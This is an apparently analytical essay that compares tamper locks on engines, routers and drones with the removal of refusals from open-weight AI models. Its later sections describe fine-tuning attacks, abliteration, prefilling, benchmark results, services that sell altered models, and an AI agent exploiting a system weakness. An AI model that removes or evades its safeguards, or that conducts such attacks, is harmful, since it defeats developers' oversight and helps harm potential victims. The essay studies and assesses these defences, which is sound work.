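The available figures on older vehicles suggest that tampering is common. In late 2017 British roadside inspectors searched several thousand lorries and found devices for cheating emissions controls on roughly one in thirteen. Inspectors tend to stop lorries they already suspect, which would raise the figure, but they could miss a well-hidden emulator or an altered software file, which would lower it.

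VicOne's *How the Euro 7 Emissions Regulation Redefines Compliance for the Automotive Industry* cites a much larger estimate from DIAS, an EU-funded research project on tampering. DIAS estimated that four to six million vehicles built to the Euro 6 and Euro VI standards "potentially faced tampering issues" in 2022. That wording leaves it unclear whether owners had altered that many. VicOne, which sells security products to carmakers, also counted almost 200 online discussions a day in 2024 about manipulating exhaust treatment systems. These discussions show interest in the subject, but their number doesn't measure how many emulators are in use, since one emulator could prompt fifty messages or none.

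Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany began counting exhaust particles at periodic inspections of diesel vehicles in 2022 and 2023. The older smoke test often missed a removed filter, because a modern engine produces little visible smoke even without one. A particle counter detects the missing filter whatever the engine's software reports. A high count doesn't show whether the owner removed the filter or it cracked. The counter also doesn't measure NOx, so a lorry with a urea emulator can pass.

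None of these figures compares tampering before and after makers had to lock their software. The best evidence on the earlier locks comes from the American diesel pickups, where the locks did not keep aftermarket companies out. But they may have reduced the number of people who could write a tune, which would have left the EPA with fewer companies to pursue.

### Copyright, research and repair

In the United States, breaking a software lock can also violate copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including engine software. A farmer who bypassed a tractor's password to make a legal repair could therefore still break the law. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions and reviews them every three years.

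Owners' advocates asked for an exemption for vehicles in the 2015 review, and the EPA objected. The agency wrote that most software changes it had seen in enforcement were meant to increase power or save fuel, and that these often raised emissions. It feared the exemption would make illegal tampering easier.

In October 2015 the Librarian nevertheless granted an exemption that let owners get past the locks for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification, starting a year later. It did not cover changes that broke other laws, including the EPA's rules, so delete tunes stayed illegal. A separate exemption covered good-faith security research.

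The Librarian renewed the repair exemption in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and since 2018 owners have been allowed to let someone else do the work. But the exemption permits only getting past a lock. The law still bans selling tools for that purpose, so an owner who can't write such a tool may gain little.

The Volkswagen scandal became public after the EPA objected and before the Librarian decided, and it gave researchers a strong argument. The locks that kept owners from altering engine software also kept outsiders from finding the maker's defeat device in it. Investigators first noticed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, which required no access to the code. Access was more useful later, when researchers analysed the software and showed how it recognised an official test.

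Engine makers argue that emissions law requires them to restrict repair tools. Schaeffer (2025) opposed a Maryland bill on farm equipment repair, saying it would open up emissions software. Schaeffer argued that a maker could be liable for supplying a defeat device if it gave customers a tool to override the limits on a tractor that has run out of urea.

The EPA's 2023 rule gives this argument some support. If a maker sells a tool that lets an independent mechanic modify the control unit, every setting the tool can reach counts as adjustable, and the engine must meet the standards at all of them. But a tool that installs only the maker's signed, certified software doesn't add any settings that pollute more. The makers therefore have a good case for withholding tools that can write any value, but a much weaker one for withholding tools that read faults, pair a new part or reinstall approved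 software. The EPA's 2026 repair guidance also weakens the claim that a temporary override is always illegal.

Advocates of independent repair reply that the locks protect the makers' repair business as well as air quality. If only a dealer's tool can make a new part work, the owner has to pay the dealer. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and two states sued John Deere, alleging that it drove up prices by keeping its full repair software for its own dealers. Schaeffer answered that makers had given customers more tools, training and documents over the previous five years, partly through agreements with farmers' organisations.

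Schaeffer attached the EPA's diesel pickup study as evidence of the danger. The study shows that tampering is widespread, but the owners in it bought their tunes from specialist companies, so it doesn't show that giving mechanics better repair tools would lead to more tampering.

European law tries to settle the conflict by making the maker justify each restriction. Under Euro 7, a maker can't use tampering to justify withholding what other companies need to develop and install compatible replacement parts, unless it can show that doing so is proportionate. Independent traders are still worried, and HGV Ireland reports that an organisation of parts distributors has raised concerns about the new protections.

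In 2026 the European Union also set out to let independent repairers reprogram control units on the same terms as authorised ones, by requiring makers to give the necessary software or information to companies that build diagnostic tools. It deferred this requirement to give makers time to prepare, so the new locks are being introduced before independent repairers get this access.

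## Firmware locks on Wi-Fi routers and drones

Wi-Fi routers and drones run on firmware, which is software stored in the device. As with an engine control unit, anyone who can rewrite the firmware may be able to remove the maker's limits. In 2014 American regulators ordered makers to protect the radio settings of 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment, and some makers went further and blocked all outside software. The Chinese drone maker DJI restricted where its drones could fly, although no law required it to. In January 2025 it replaced its restrictions in the United States with warnings.

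### Wi-Fi and weather radar

Some American airports use a dedicated weather radar to detect wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can endanger a plane as it lands or takes off. The radar sends out pulses and picks up their faint echoes, which another transmitter on the same frequency can drown out. Sanders, Drocella and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment*, warn that a device transmitting a few milliwatts can interfere with a radar tens of kilometres away.

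These radars work between 5.60 and 5.65 GHz. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian use of the radio spectrum, opened that range to Wi-Fi in 2003 on condition that the equipment avoided radar. A router must listen for radar pulses for one minute before it uses a channel there, and must keep listening between bursts of data. If it detects a radar, it has ten seconds to move itself and every connected device to another channel, and it must stay off the old one for at least half an hour. The router's firmware controls these steps and the transmitting power.

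Makers sold the same hardware worldwide and let the installer choose the country from a menu. Installers soon learned that they could turn off radar detection, without tools, money or skill, by choosing a country such as Brazil instead of the United States. The network then started without the one-minute wait and never had to change channel.

In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported interference with its weather radars. In its *First Report and Order* (2014), the FCC blamed most of the cases it could explain on people who had changed a device's software settings to use frequencies it was not certified for. These devices typically ran at high power in elevated places, and the FCC aimed its warnings mainly at wireless internet providers.

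The FCC added that it had traced no case to certified equipment working properly. But Sanders and colleagues, who worked for the agency that manages the government's own radio frequencies, report that some devices caused interference even though nobody had tampered with them. These devices failed to recognise certain radars because the certification tests had covered too narrow a range of pulses. A software lock could not have prevented that interference.

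### The 2014 rule and the 2015 guidance

On 31 March 2014 the FCC ordered makers to secure the software of all 5 GHz devices against changes that would let them operate outside their certified limits. It let makers choose the method but required them to describe it when they applied for certification.

The FCC rejected two stronger measures. The network equipment maker Cisco wanted routers to stop using the radar bands if anyone but the manufacturer altered their firmware, but the FCC thought this would add cost for little benefit. It also decided not to make devices broadcast an identifying signal, although it accepted that such a signal would help its inspectors find the source of interference.

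The IEEE 802 committee, which writes the standards for Wi-Fi, had proposed applying the rule only to devices that control a network, such as routers. The FCC extended it to phones and laptops because someone could reprogram them to act as routers. The rule therefore covered millions of households, although the known interference came largely from outdoor equipment run by businesses.

The requirements took effect for new equipment in June 2015, according to the prpl Foundation (2015), an industry group. From 2 June 2016, makers could no longer market devices approved only under the old rules, according to an FCC answer copied in *New ruling by FCC limits modification*. The FCC permanently exempted equipment that was already installed.

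The trouble came from the FCC's instructions for applicants. In *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2014), the agency asked makers how they prevented unauthorised changes and kept people from loading foreign versions of the firmware. In a new version issued on 18 March 2015, it also asked how the device was "protected from 'flashing' and the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT".

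Flashing means writing new firmware into a device's memory. DD-WRT is free firmware that owners install in place of the manufacturer's, often to add functions or get security fixes that the manufacturer no longer provides. Some versions of such firmware also let the owner change the radio's power and channels, which was the FCC's concern. But a manufacturer reading the FCC's question would naturally conclude that the safest answer was that nobody could install DD-WRT.

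### Objections and a new wording

Developers and researchers objected that the FCC was about to end a useful practice to stop a much rarer one. Volunteers could repair security holes in routers their makers had abandoned, and researchers could test new ways of managing network traffic on ordinary hardware. A group of them proposed that the FCC instead require makers to publish their source code and fix known vulnerabilities by set deadlines.

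The Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC, 2015) argued that the FCC had no authority to regulate software that neither affects a radio transmitter nor causes interference. More than 1,000 people sent comments through a website run by the digital rights group EFF. Many were responding to a separate FCC proposal to change how it certified radio devices generally, which they feared would extend the router restrictions to other products.

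Julius Knapp, who headed the FCC's engineering office, replied on 12 November 2015 in a post copied in Ronan's *FCC update re* (2015). He wrote that the agency had never meant to require manufacturers to block all open-source firmware, and that it had revised the guidance to cover only changes that would take a device out of compliance. The repair company iFixit noted that the new version no longer mentioned DD-WRT.

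The FCC had removed its apparent demand that makers block all outside firmware, but it had not forbidden them to do so. A maker that already had such a block could keep it and still meet the requirement.

### Why a narrow duty led to a broad lock

Cheap routers usually combine the main processor and the radio on a single chip. Hackaday's *FCC Introduces Rules Banning WiFi Router Firmware Modification* (2015) argues that a ban on modifying the radio therefore inevitably bans modifying the rest.

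A maker can protect the radio's limits without locking out other firmware by storing them in separate memory that the main firmware cannot alter. The radio then stays within them whichever firmware the owner installs. Digital China Networks' *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, an application for certification, describes limits coded into a special permanent memory. But the maker has to design this separation, test it and convince the FCC that it works. The maker has much less to prove if the router accepts only the maker's own firmware.

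Few customers choose a cheap router because they can replace its firmware, so a maker loses few sales by blocking replacements. Blocking them mainly harms the minority who wanted to install other software for lawful reasons. In another application filed under the revised guidance, also titled *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, the maker said that the Wi-Fi software was embedded in the system firmware, in memory that third parties could not access. The new wording therefore did not make every maker abandon such locks, though one application does not show how common they were.

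Many of the European moped makers' customers wanted more speed, and the makers had done hardly anything beyond what the law listed. Router makers faced little such pressure from customers, and a broad lock cost them less than a narrow one.

### The settlement with TP-Link

On 1 August 2016 the FCC announced a settlement with TP-Link, a large router maker, that dealt with one lock that was too weak and another that was too strong. According to Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation*, TP-Link had sold routers in the United States that let owners raise the transmitting power above the permitted level by changing the country code. The company agreed to pay $200,000 and remove the setting.

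This violation concerned the 2.4 GHz band, not the 5 GHz band shared with weather radar. But Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers* recounts that TP-Link had also begun blocking third-party firmware to meet the new 5 GHz rules. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty* (2016), written by communications lawyers, reports that the FCC thought blocking all such firmware went too far.

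TP-Link therefore agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. In practice, it had to investigate designs that would allow this while keeping the radio within its limits. The agreement did not require every TP-Link router to accept DD-WRT, and it bound only one company. Still, the FCC had established that a maker could comply with the rule without locking the whole device.

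TP-Link had offered compliant firmware on its website since late 2015 and encouraged customers to install it, but customers who liked the extra power had no reason to do so.

### Interference after the rule

There is no count of how many owners altered their routers before and after 2014. Sanders and colleagues reproduce the nearest substitute, a list of the FCC's enforcement actions over radar avoidance. It contains 53 actions from January 2007 to September 2019. The FCC took 31 of them from 2010 through 2013, and 13 from 2016 through September 2019.

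That fall is weak evidence that the lock worked. The FCC listed each stage of a case separately, so some companies appear several times, and the total depends on how hard the agency looked for violations. The FCC had also suspended certification of new radar-avoiding devices for nearly three years while it investigated the early cases, and Sanders and colleagues report that the industry then began policing its own installers. Those changes could have reduced tampering even without the 2014 rule.

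The problem persisted. In August 2019 the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each against three internet providers in Puerto Rico that had disabled radar avoidance near San Juan's weather radar, according to the engineering firm Rhein Tech. The providers may have used older equipment, which the FCC had exempted and which often stays in service for about ten years. Sanders and colleagues concluded that if installers can disable such a feature, some will, even knowing they will be fined when caught.

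### Europe's unused clause

Europe wrote a similar power into law in the same year. Article 3(3)(i) of *Directive 2014/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets the European Commission require that certain classes of radio equipment accept new software only if the combination has been shown to comply. Article 4 requires makers of the equipment and of the software to tell the authorities which combinations they have assessed.

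This would be harder on volunteers than the American rule. The FCC objected to firmware that took the radio outside its permitted limits, whereas the European clause would block any firmware that nobody had assessed, even if it did not change how the radio worked. A project like DD-WRT might have to show compliance for each of the many router models it supports.

The clause has no effect until the European Commission names the equipment it covers. In its call for evidence of 29 April, *Activation of EU rules on radio equipment for reconfigurable radio systems* (2025), the Commission planned a regulation for the second quarter of 2026. In March 2026, almost twelve years after the directive, the radio amateurs' association IARU Region 1 (2026) still listed adopting no new rules among the options. It also noted that the plan was aimed partly at specialised communities that supply firmware.

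The German electrical industry association ZVEI argues that the question matters only for the small group of devices whose radio settings can change through software. If the Commission accepts that, it could write a rule covering far fewer devices than the directive would let it cover. The American experience suggests that the Commission would also have to state whether manufacturers may comply by blocking all outside software.

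### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced flight restrictions in 2013. The drone used GPS to find its position and compared it with a stored map of restricted areas. It warned its user near such an area and would not fly into it (Fortune, 2015). According to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*, the map included airports, power plants and government buildings such as the White House, and the system could also apply temporary restrictions around emergencies such as wildfires.

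DJI chose to build flight restrictions into its drones. Aviation law restricted where people could fly but did not require the drone to stop them, so an owner who removed DJI's restriction was not removing a limit the law required. DJI was in much the same position as an AI developer that voluntarily trains its model to refuse some requests.

A pilot with permission to fly in a restricted area could apply to DJI for an unlocking licence. Others bypassed the lock. The drone relied on its GPS reading, its map and the settings that controlled the firmware's response near a restricted area, so interfering with any of these could defeat the lock. In 2017 owners worked out how to change the settings with DJI's own maintenance software, and DJI responded with new firmware. An owner who declined the update could keep the altered settings for a time, but would miss other improvements. It is not clear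 how many people did this.

DJI itself ended the restrictions. On 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) began replacing its American map with official FAA data and turning the no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app warns the pilot but the drone keeps flying. It had begun making the same change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024. Owners had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update, so DJI removed the restriction through the same online updates it had used to maintain it.

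DJI gave several reasons. Regulators held pilots responsible for their flights and had not made such restrictions compulsory in more than a decade. The FAA's automated system could approve many flights near airports instantly, but pilots then had to wait for DJI's staff to review a second application, which delayed businesses and, more seriously, emergency services. DJI's map also disagreed with the FAA's in places. The company denied that American politics had influenced the decision, although Congress had been debating restrictions on Chinese drones.

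The delays are a convincing reason to change the system, but DJI could have reduced them by accepting the FAA's approvals automatically. DJI instead removed the restriction altogether, which also removed the protection against pilots who did not know or care where they were flying.

DJI said there was no evidence of increased risk after the change in Europe, but it published no flight data with this claim and had an interest in making it. The FAA collects pilots' reports of drones near airports, but a pilot who glimpses a drone can rarely identify the model, let alone tell whether its owner has installed an update. These reports therefore can't reliably show how the change affected flights near airports.

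Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) reports that in the week before DJI lifted its US restrictions, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Critics cited the accident as a reason to keep the restrictions, which were still in force when it happened. The accident shows that the restrictions did not stop every dangerous flight, but a single case cannot show how many they prevented.

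### What made a lock last

The FCC's 2015 guidance recommended digital signatures and described distributing firmware without any such check as weak security. The strongest version builds the signature check into the chip at the factory. The check runs before the firmware does, so an owner can't remove it by rewriting the firmware.

But a signature shows only who made the firmware. TP-Link's own firmware let users pick the wrong country, and DJI's own tools gave owners access to the flight settings, so neither group had to forge a signature. Sanders and colleagues therefore advise regulators to search all of a device's menus for settings that turn a safeguard off, a search the FCC's laboratory did not generally do.

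Updates can close such gaps, and DJI was better placed than router makers to get them installed. Its customers used an app that regularly went online, and they wanted new maps and features, so DJI could deliver stronger restrictions along with them. A router can run for years without contacting its maker, and the internet providers that disabled radar avoidance had good reason to ignore any update that would restore it.

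Manufacturers' updates can also weaken a safeguard. Sanders and colleagues found cases in which new firmware had accidentally impaired radar avoidance. The FCC does not generally retest a device after a firmware change, and the manufacturers' engineers usually lacked the equipment to test it. The affected devices still carried their certification stickers, although they no longer behaved like the ones the laboratory had tested.

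A lock that depends on updates also needs a maker that is able and allowed to supply them. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones to its list of equipment that poses a national security risk, and in March 2026 it added foreign-made consumer routers. Under FCC rules, these listings would have barred makers from updating the firmware of already approved models. The agency waived the ban, and on 8 May 2026 the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029. Without the waiver, owners of a fully locked router could not have received security fixes from the maker or from volunteers.

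In the United States, the FCC required a lock on routers but no identifying signal. The FAA never required a lock on drones, but it did require most of them to broadcast their identity and position, which DJI compares to a licence plate. This requirement does not restrict lawful users, and it helps the authorities find violators, but only after the flight has begun. Owners of drones under 250 grams can also switch the signal off, according to Engadget.

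Demand mattered as much as the technology. Relatively few people wanted to disable radar avoidance, but those who did could offer a better internet service by doing so, and they only had to change a setting in a menu. Many more people had a lawful reason to want DJI's restrictions removed, including businesses and emergency services that already had permission to fly. They could openly press DJI for a change, and DJI had no legal duty to refuse.

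## Removing safeguards from released models by fine-tuning

A router's chip can check firmware for the maker's signature before running it. A downloaded model has no such check, because the user supplies both the computer and the software that runs the weights. The model's refusals therefore last only if removing them is difficult or ruins the model. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly measured how difficult removal is and have usually found it easy.

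### Why refusals come off easily

A model that refuses to explain how to break into a company's network often contains a lot of knowledge about the subject. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

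A fine-tuning attack reverses that change. The model can already write the answers, so the extra training only has to adjust the weights slightly to make it more likely to give them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes common methods that adjust a small share of the weights and freeze the rest, which greatly reduces the computing required. Businesses use the same methods to adapt models to their own work, so a developer that blocked them would lose much of the benefit of publishing the weights.

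Refusal also depends on a small part of a model's internal computation. As the model processes a request, it calculates long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal representations, in which particular patterns correspond to features of the text, such as its language. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes that refusal often concentrates in a few such patterns. The model declines a request when these patterns are strong, so suppressing them makes it handle the request like any other.

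Someone can also edit the weights so that the model no longer forms the pattern, a method practitioners call abliteration. It requires no further training, and Lin and colleagues say it tends to cost less than fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails, for example, may end up with one that refuses less. A model's refusals and its other behavior depend on the same weights, so training that changes one can disturb the other, whereas repainting a moped doesn't affect its speed limiter.

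None of these methods gives a model knowledge it never had. If a subject was missing from the pretraining text, the attacker has to find reliable material on it, train the model for longer, and know enough to judge whether the new answers are right. This takes much more work than restoring answers the model could already write.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) use the term "safety gap" for the difference in a model's dangerous capabilities before and after its safeguards are removed. They measured it in several sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models and found that larger models had wider gaps. Larger models usually contain more knowledge, so removing their refusals exposes more dangerous capability.

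### From $200 to a single command

In 2023, soon after companies began to rely on refusal training, researchers showed that fine-tuning could undo it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than 20 cents using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. Their version refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

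Both prices covered only the computing. The researchers' time and expertise would have cost far more, so in 2023 an ordinary user could not have repeated the work for around $200.

The skill required has since fallen sharply. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, reports that until November 2025 people needed a working knowledge of a model's internals to remove its refusals. A free tool released late that year reduced the job to one command. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* also reports that the process became dramatically more accessible and popular within months.

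Removing safeguards has also become fast. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on Friday 14 August 2026, and within two days another team had removed its refusals, according to EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026). In September 2026, a company began selling access to altered models for $20 a month. Mills reports in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (2026) that the service removed the safeguards from major models in under ten minutes in independent tests.

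### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Such cases are hard to compare because each team picks its own model, method and definition of success. They also tend to be successes, since failed attempts are less interesting to announce. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *TAMPERBENCH* by running the same attacks on many models and scoring them all the same way. They released the first version in February 2026 and revised it for a conference that August.

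They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model, each trained by other researchers to resist tampering.

Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless material, to see how much safety a well-meaning user might destroy. Six trained the model on harmful examples, and three of those used "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with tricks people use in prompts to get round refusals. The ninth left the weights unchanged and disturbed the model's internal representations while it ran.

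To measure safety, the team gave each model harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader. A refusal scores close to 0, and a compliant, specific and convincing answer scores close to 1. To measure usefulness, the team used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result, as long as the model had lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. For example, a model that scored 50% before the attack had to score at least 45% afterwards.

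Without that condition, the results would have overstated the danger. When the team ignored usefulness and sought only the highest harm score, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model no longer refused, but it had also lost much of the ability that might have made its answers dangerous. An attacker who wants real help has to avoid this loss, so the condition makes the assessment of the threat more realistic.

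Even with the condition, every model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The five specially trained versions did little better overall, and the one with the clearest improvement had lost much of its general ability before any attack.

One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. But the two plain forms of harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and 0.81, and the other three harmful training attacks scored between 0.76 and 0.79. An attacker would therefore have lost little by using any of the other five. A defence against only the most damaging attack would achieve little, because the attacker could switch to another.

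Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, but less than malicious fine-tuning did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ordinary version of the model that other researchers had tried to protect, averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of training and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

The differences between model families follow no simple rule. In the Qwen3 family, the finished assistants scored somewhat lower after tampering than the base models they came from. For example, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, while its base model averaged 0.84.

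After tampering, the finished models in the Llama 3 family typically scored higher than the base models. They refused about as often but wrote better answers when they complied, so the training that made them better assistants also made them more useful to an attacker. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest scores, but it had little protection to remove, since it had already scored 0.64 before tampering.

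Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models. After the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the smaller models from their families. Larger size therefore gave no protection in that range. The leading open-weight models are far larger still, and this experiment can't show how they would respond.

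A high score shows that the safeguard has gone, but it doesn't show that the model has become dangerous, because StrongREJECT grades how specific and convincing an answer looks, and a small model can confidently give instructions that would not work. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence of how long a model keeps refusing than of how much harm follows when it stops.

### Leaving the weights unchanged

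Some users may not need to alter the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, tests two kinds of tampering that involve no training. The first uses the user's control over everything the model reads, including the standing instructions that a company would normally write for a chatbot and the opening words of the model's own reply. Because a language model continues the text it receives, a reply that starts cooperatively tends to stay cooperative. The second suppresses the refusal pattern in the model's internal representations as it runs.

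Both kinds substantially increased harmful answers in the three models tested. Developers had built safety into one model's pretraining and had designed another to become useless if someone fine-tuned it for harm. Nobody fine-tuned the second model, so its safeguard had little chance to work.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and argues that attackers will probably try such cheap methods before paying for fine-tuning. The evidence is still limited, since the three models in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* had only about 1, 1.7 and 9 billion weights. The methods also vary in strength. In TamperBench, the attack that did not change the weights had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

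Some electric bicycle kits work in much the same way. They leave the motor's software unchanged but feed it a false speed, so an inspector who compared the software with the maker's original would find no difference. Similarly, checking that someone's copy of a model matched the published file could not show whether the model still refused harmful requests when that person used it.

### Half an hour and $20

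The American rule for carburettors accepted a seal if getting past it took more than half an hour or cost more than $20 (roughly $100 today). Qwen3.8-27B is a good test case because it is recent and small enough for one person to handle.

The first case is a user who removes the refusals themselves instead of using a copy someone else has altered. The model has 27.78 billion weights, which take up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. If renting one costs $3 an hour and the job takes two hours, the total is $6, well below the limit.

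The result for time is less clear-cut. The EPA's half-hour measured a mechanic's work, but this user types a command and can then leave the machine running. The safeguard fails the test unless the machine's time counts as well as the user's, and even then it passes only because the job is assumed to take two hours. At the ten minutes or less that Mills reports, it would fail either way.

Most users would not alter the model themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. Compressed to about half a byte per weight, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes. The download is free and takes about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Users would have to download some copy anyway, and the altered one takes no longer than the original. The $20 subscription is also within the limit and requires no technical skill.

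The largest models are harder to alter. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 70 of the same processors, or $210 an hour at the same assumed price, so the bill would exceed $100 in just under half an hour. Its refusals might therefore pass the test for the first person who tried to remove them, but they would not pass for the customers of a company that ran an altered copy and sold access to it.

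### The trade in altered models

People share altered models mainly on Hugging Face, the largest website for publishing open-weight models. Garcia and colleagues found 3,471 original models published there between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. They also found 8,164 compressed copies, which other users had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers.

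Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels that indicate missing safeguards. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 "uncensored" models in 2025, but their count includes models that never had safeguards. The figure of 3,471 is the closest to a count of tampering, but it relies on an AI model's classifications, which nobody checked by hand.

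Downloads are an even weaker guide to demand for tampering. Lin and colleagues report that 25 of the models they studied had each passed a million downloads. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had passed 19 million, but it is a base model that its developer had never trained to refuse, so its downloads aren't evidence of that demand. One program can also download the same model many times.

The one-command tool increased supply. Makers published about 89 altered originals a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. But the number of applications built on altered models began to rise in mid-2025, before the tool existed, as the models became easier to install. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more to users than the number of models available.

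At least 1,055 accounts had produced altered models, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying was far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, which had published 936 copies, but Garcia and colleagues report that further copies still circulate. Businesses take part too. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model, which volunteers repackaged 73 times.

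Many people have lawful reasons to want such a model. Security testers need one that will attack a system when its owner has hired them to test it. Researchers use one to study how refusal works or to generate harmful examples for training filters. Refusal training can make a model decline harmless requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons. These users resemble the drone pilots who had permission to fly but still had to get past DJI's lock.

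The applications suggest a similar mixture of motives. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, while the rest could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. A program that processes thousands of documents may use an altered model because an unexpected refusal would interrupt the job. However, these figures don't show how many users have each motive.

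### Evidence of misuse

The clearest harm comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People altered the published models specifically to produce this illegal content.

Lin and colleagues found that 52 of the 188 web applications they examined ran on uncensored language models. They also found 32 related listings on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. Some of the services offered malicious code or sexual role-play involving children. But the totals are not counts of criminal services, because the study's definition of misuse also covers erotic role-play between adults, which is lawful in many countries.

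On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to closed models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

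This shows that attackers use open models, but not how often, because the agency did not distinguish open models from resold access. It also did not establish that the attackers had removed any safeguards. It added that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and that ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The models made attacks faster and cheaper, and such attacks can still do great damage to organisations that have neglected those measures.

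Some attackers may not need an altered model. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI, described older open models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that if a model refused, the attacker could start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

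## Training models to resist tampering

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they rarely use tamper-resistant training, which aims to keep models refusing after someone else has changed the weights. In 2024 one method appeared to withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while ordinary safeguards failed after a handful. Within months, other researchers broke it by slightly changing the attacks. Newer methods resist some attacks better, but none has held up against the full range of possible attacks.

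### Attacking the model during training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It repeatedly attacks the model, measures how well each attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack works less well.

They applied it mainly to dangerous knowledge, using Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering by itself. Training pushes the model's internal representations of text on dangerous biology, for example, towards random values, which makes them useless for answering questions. The model also trains on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

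The second stage repeats a cycle 750 times. In each cycle, the program fine-tunes the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. Each step adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of examples. At several points during the attack, the program tests the model on a separate batch of dangerous text. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would have been less effective. Calculating the ideal adjustment would require tracing its effects through all 64 steps, which takes far too much computation for a model this size. TAR instead calculates which adjustment would help at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

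How well this training works depends heavily on how developers define a failed attack. An earlier method, by Henderson and colleagues, aimed to maximise the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so an attacker only had to keep going. They got better results by maximising entropy, which means training the model to spread its guesses evenly over every possible next piece of text after an attack. With this method, the simulated attacker's error stayed high throughout.

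The whole objective is:

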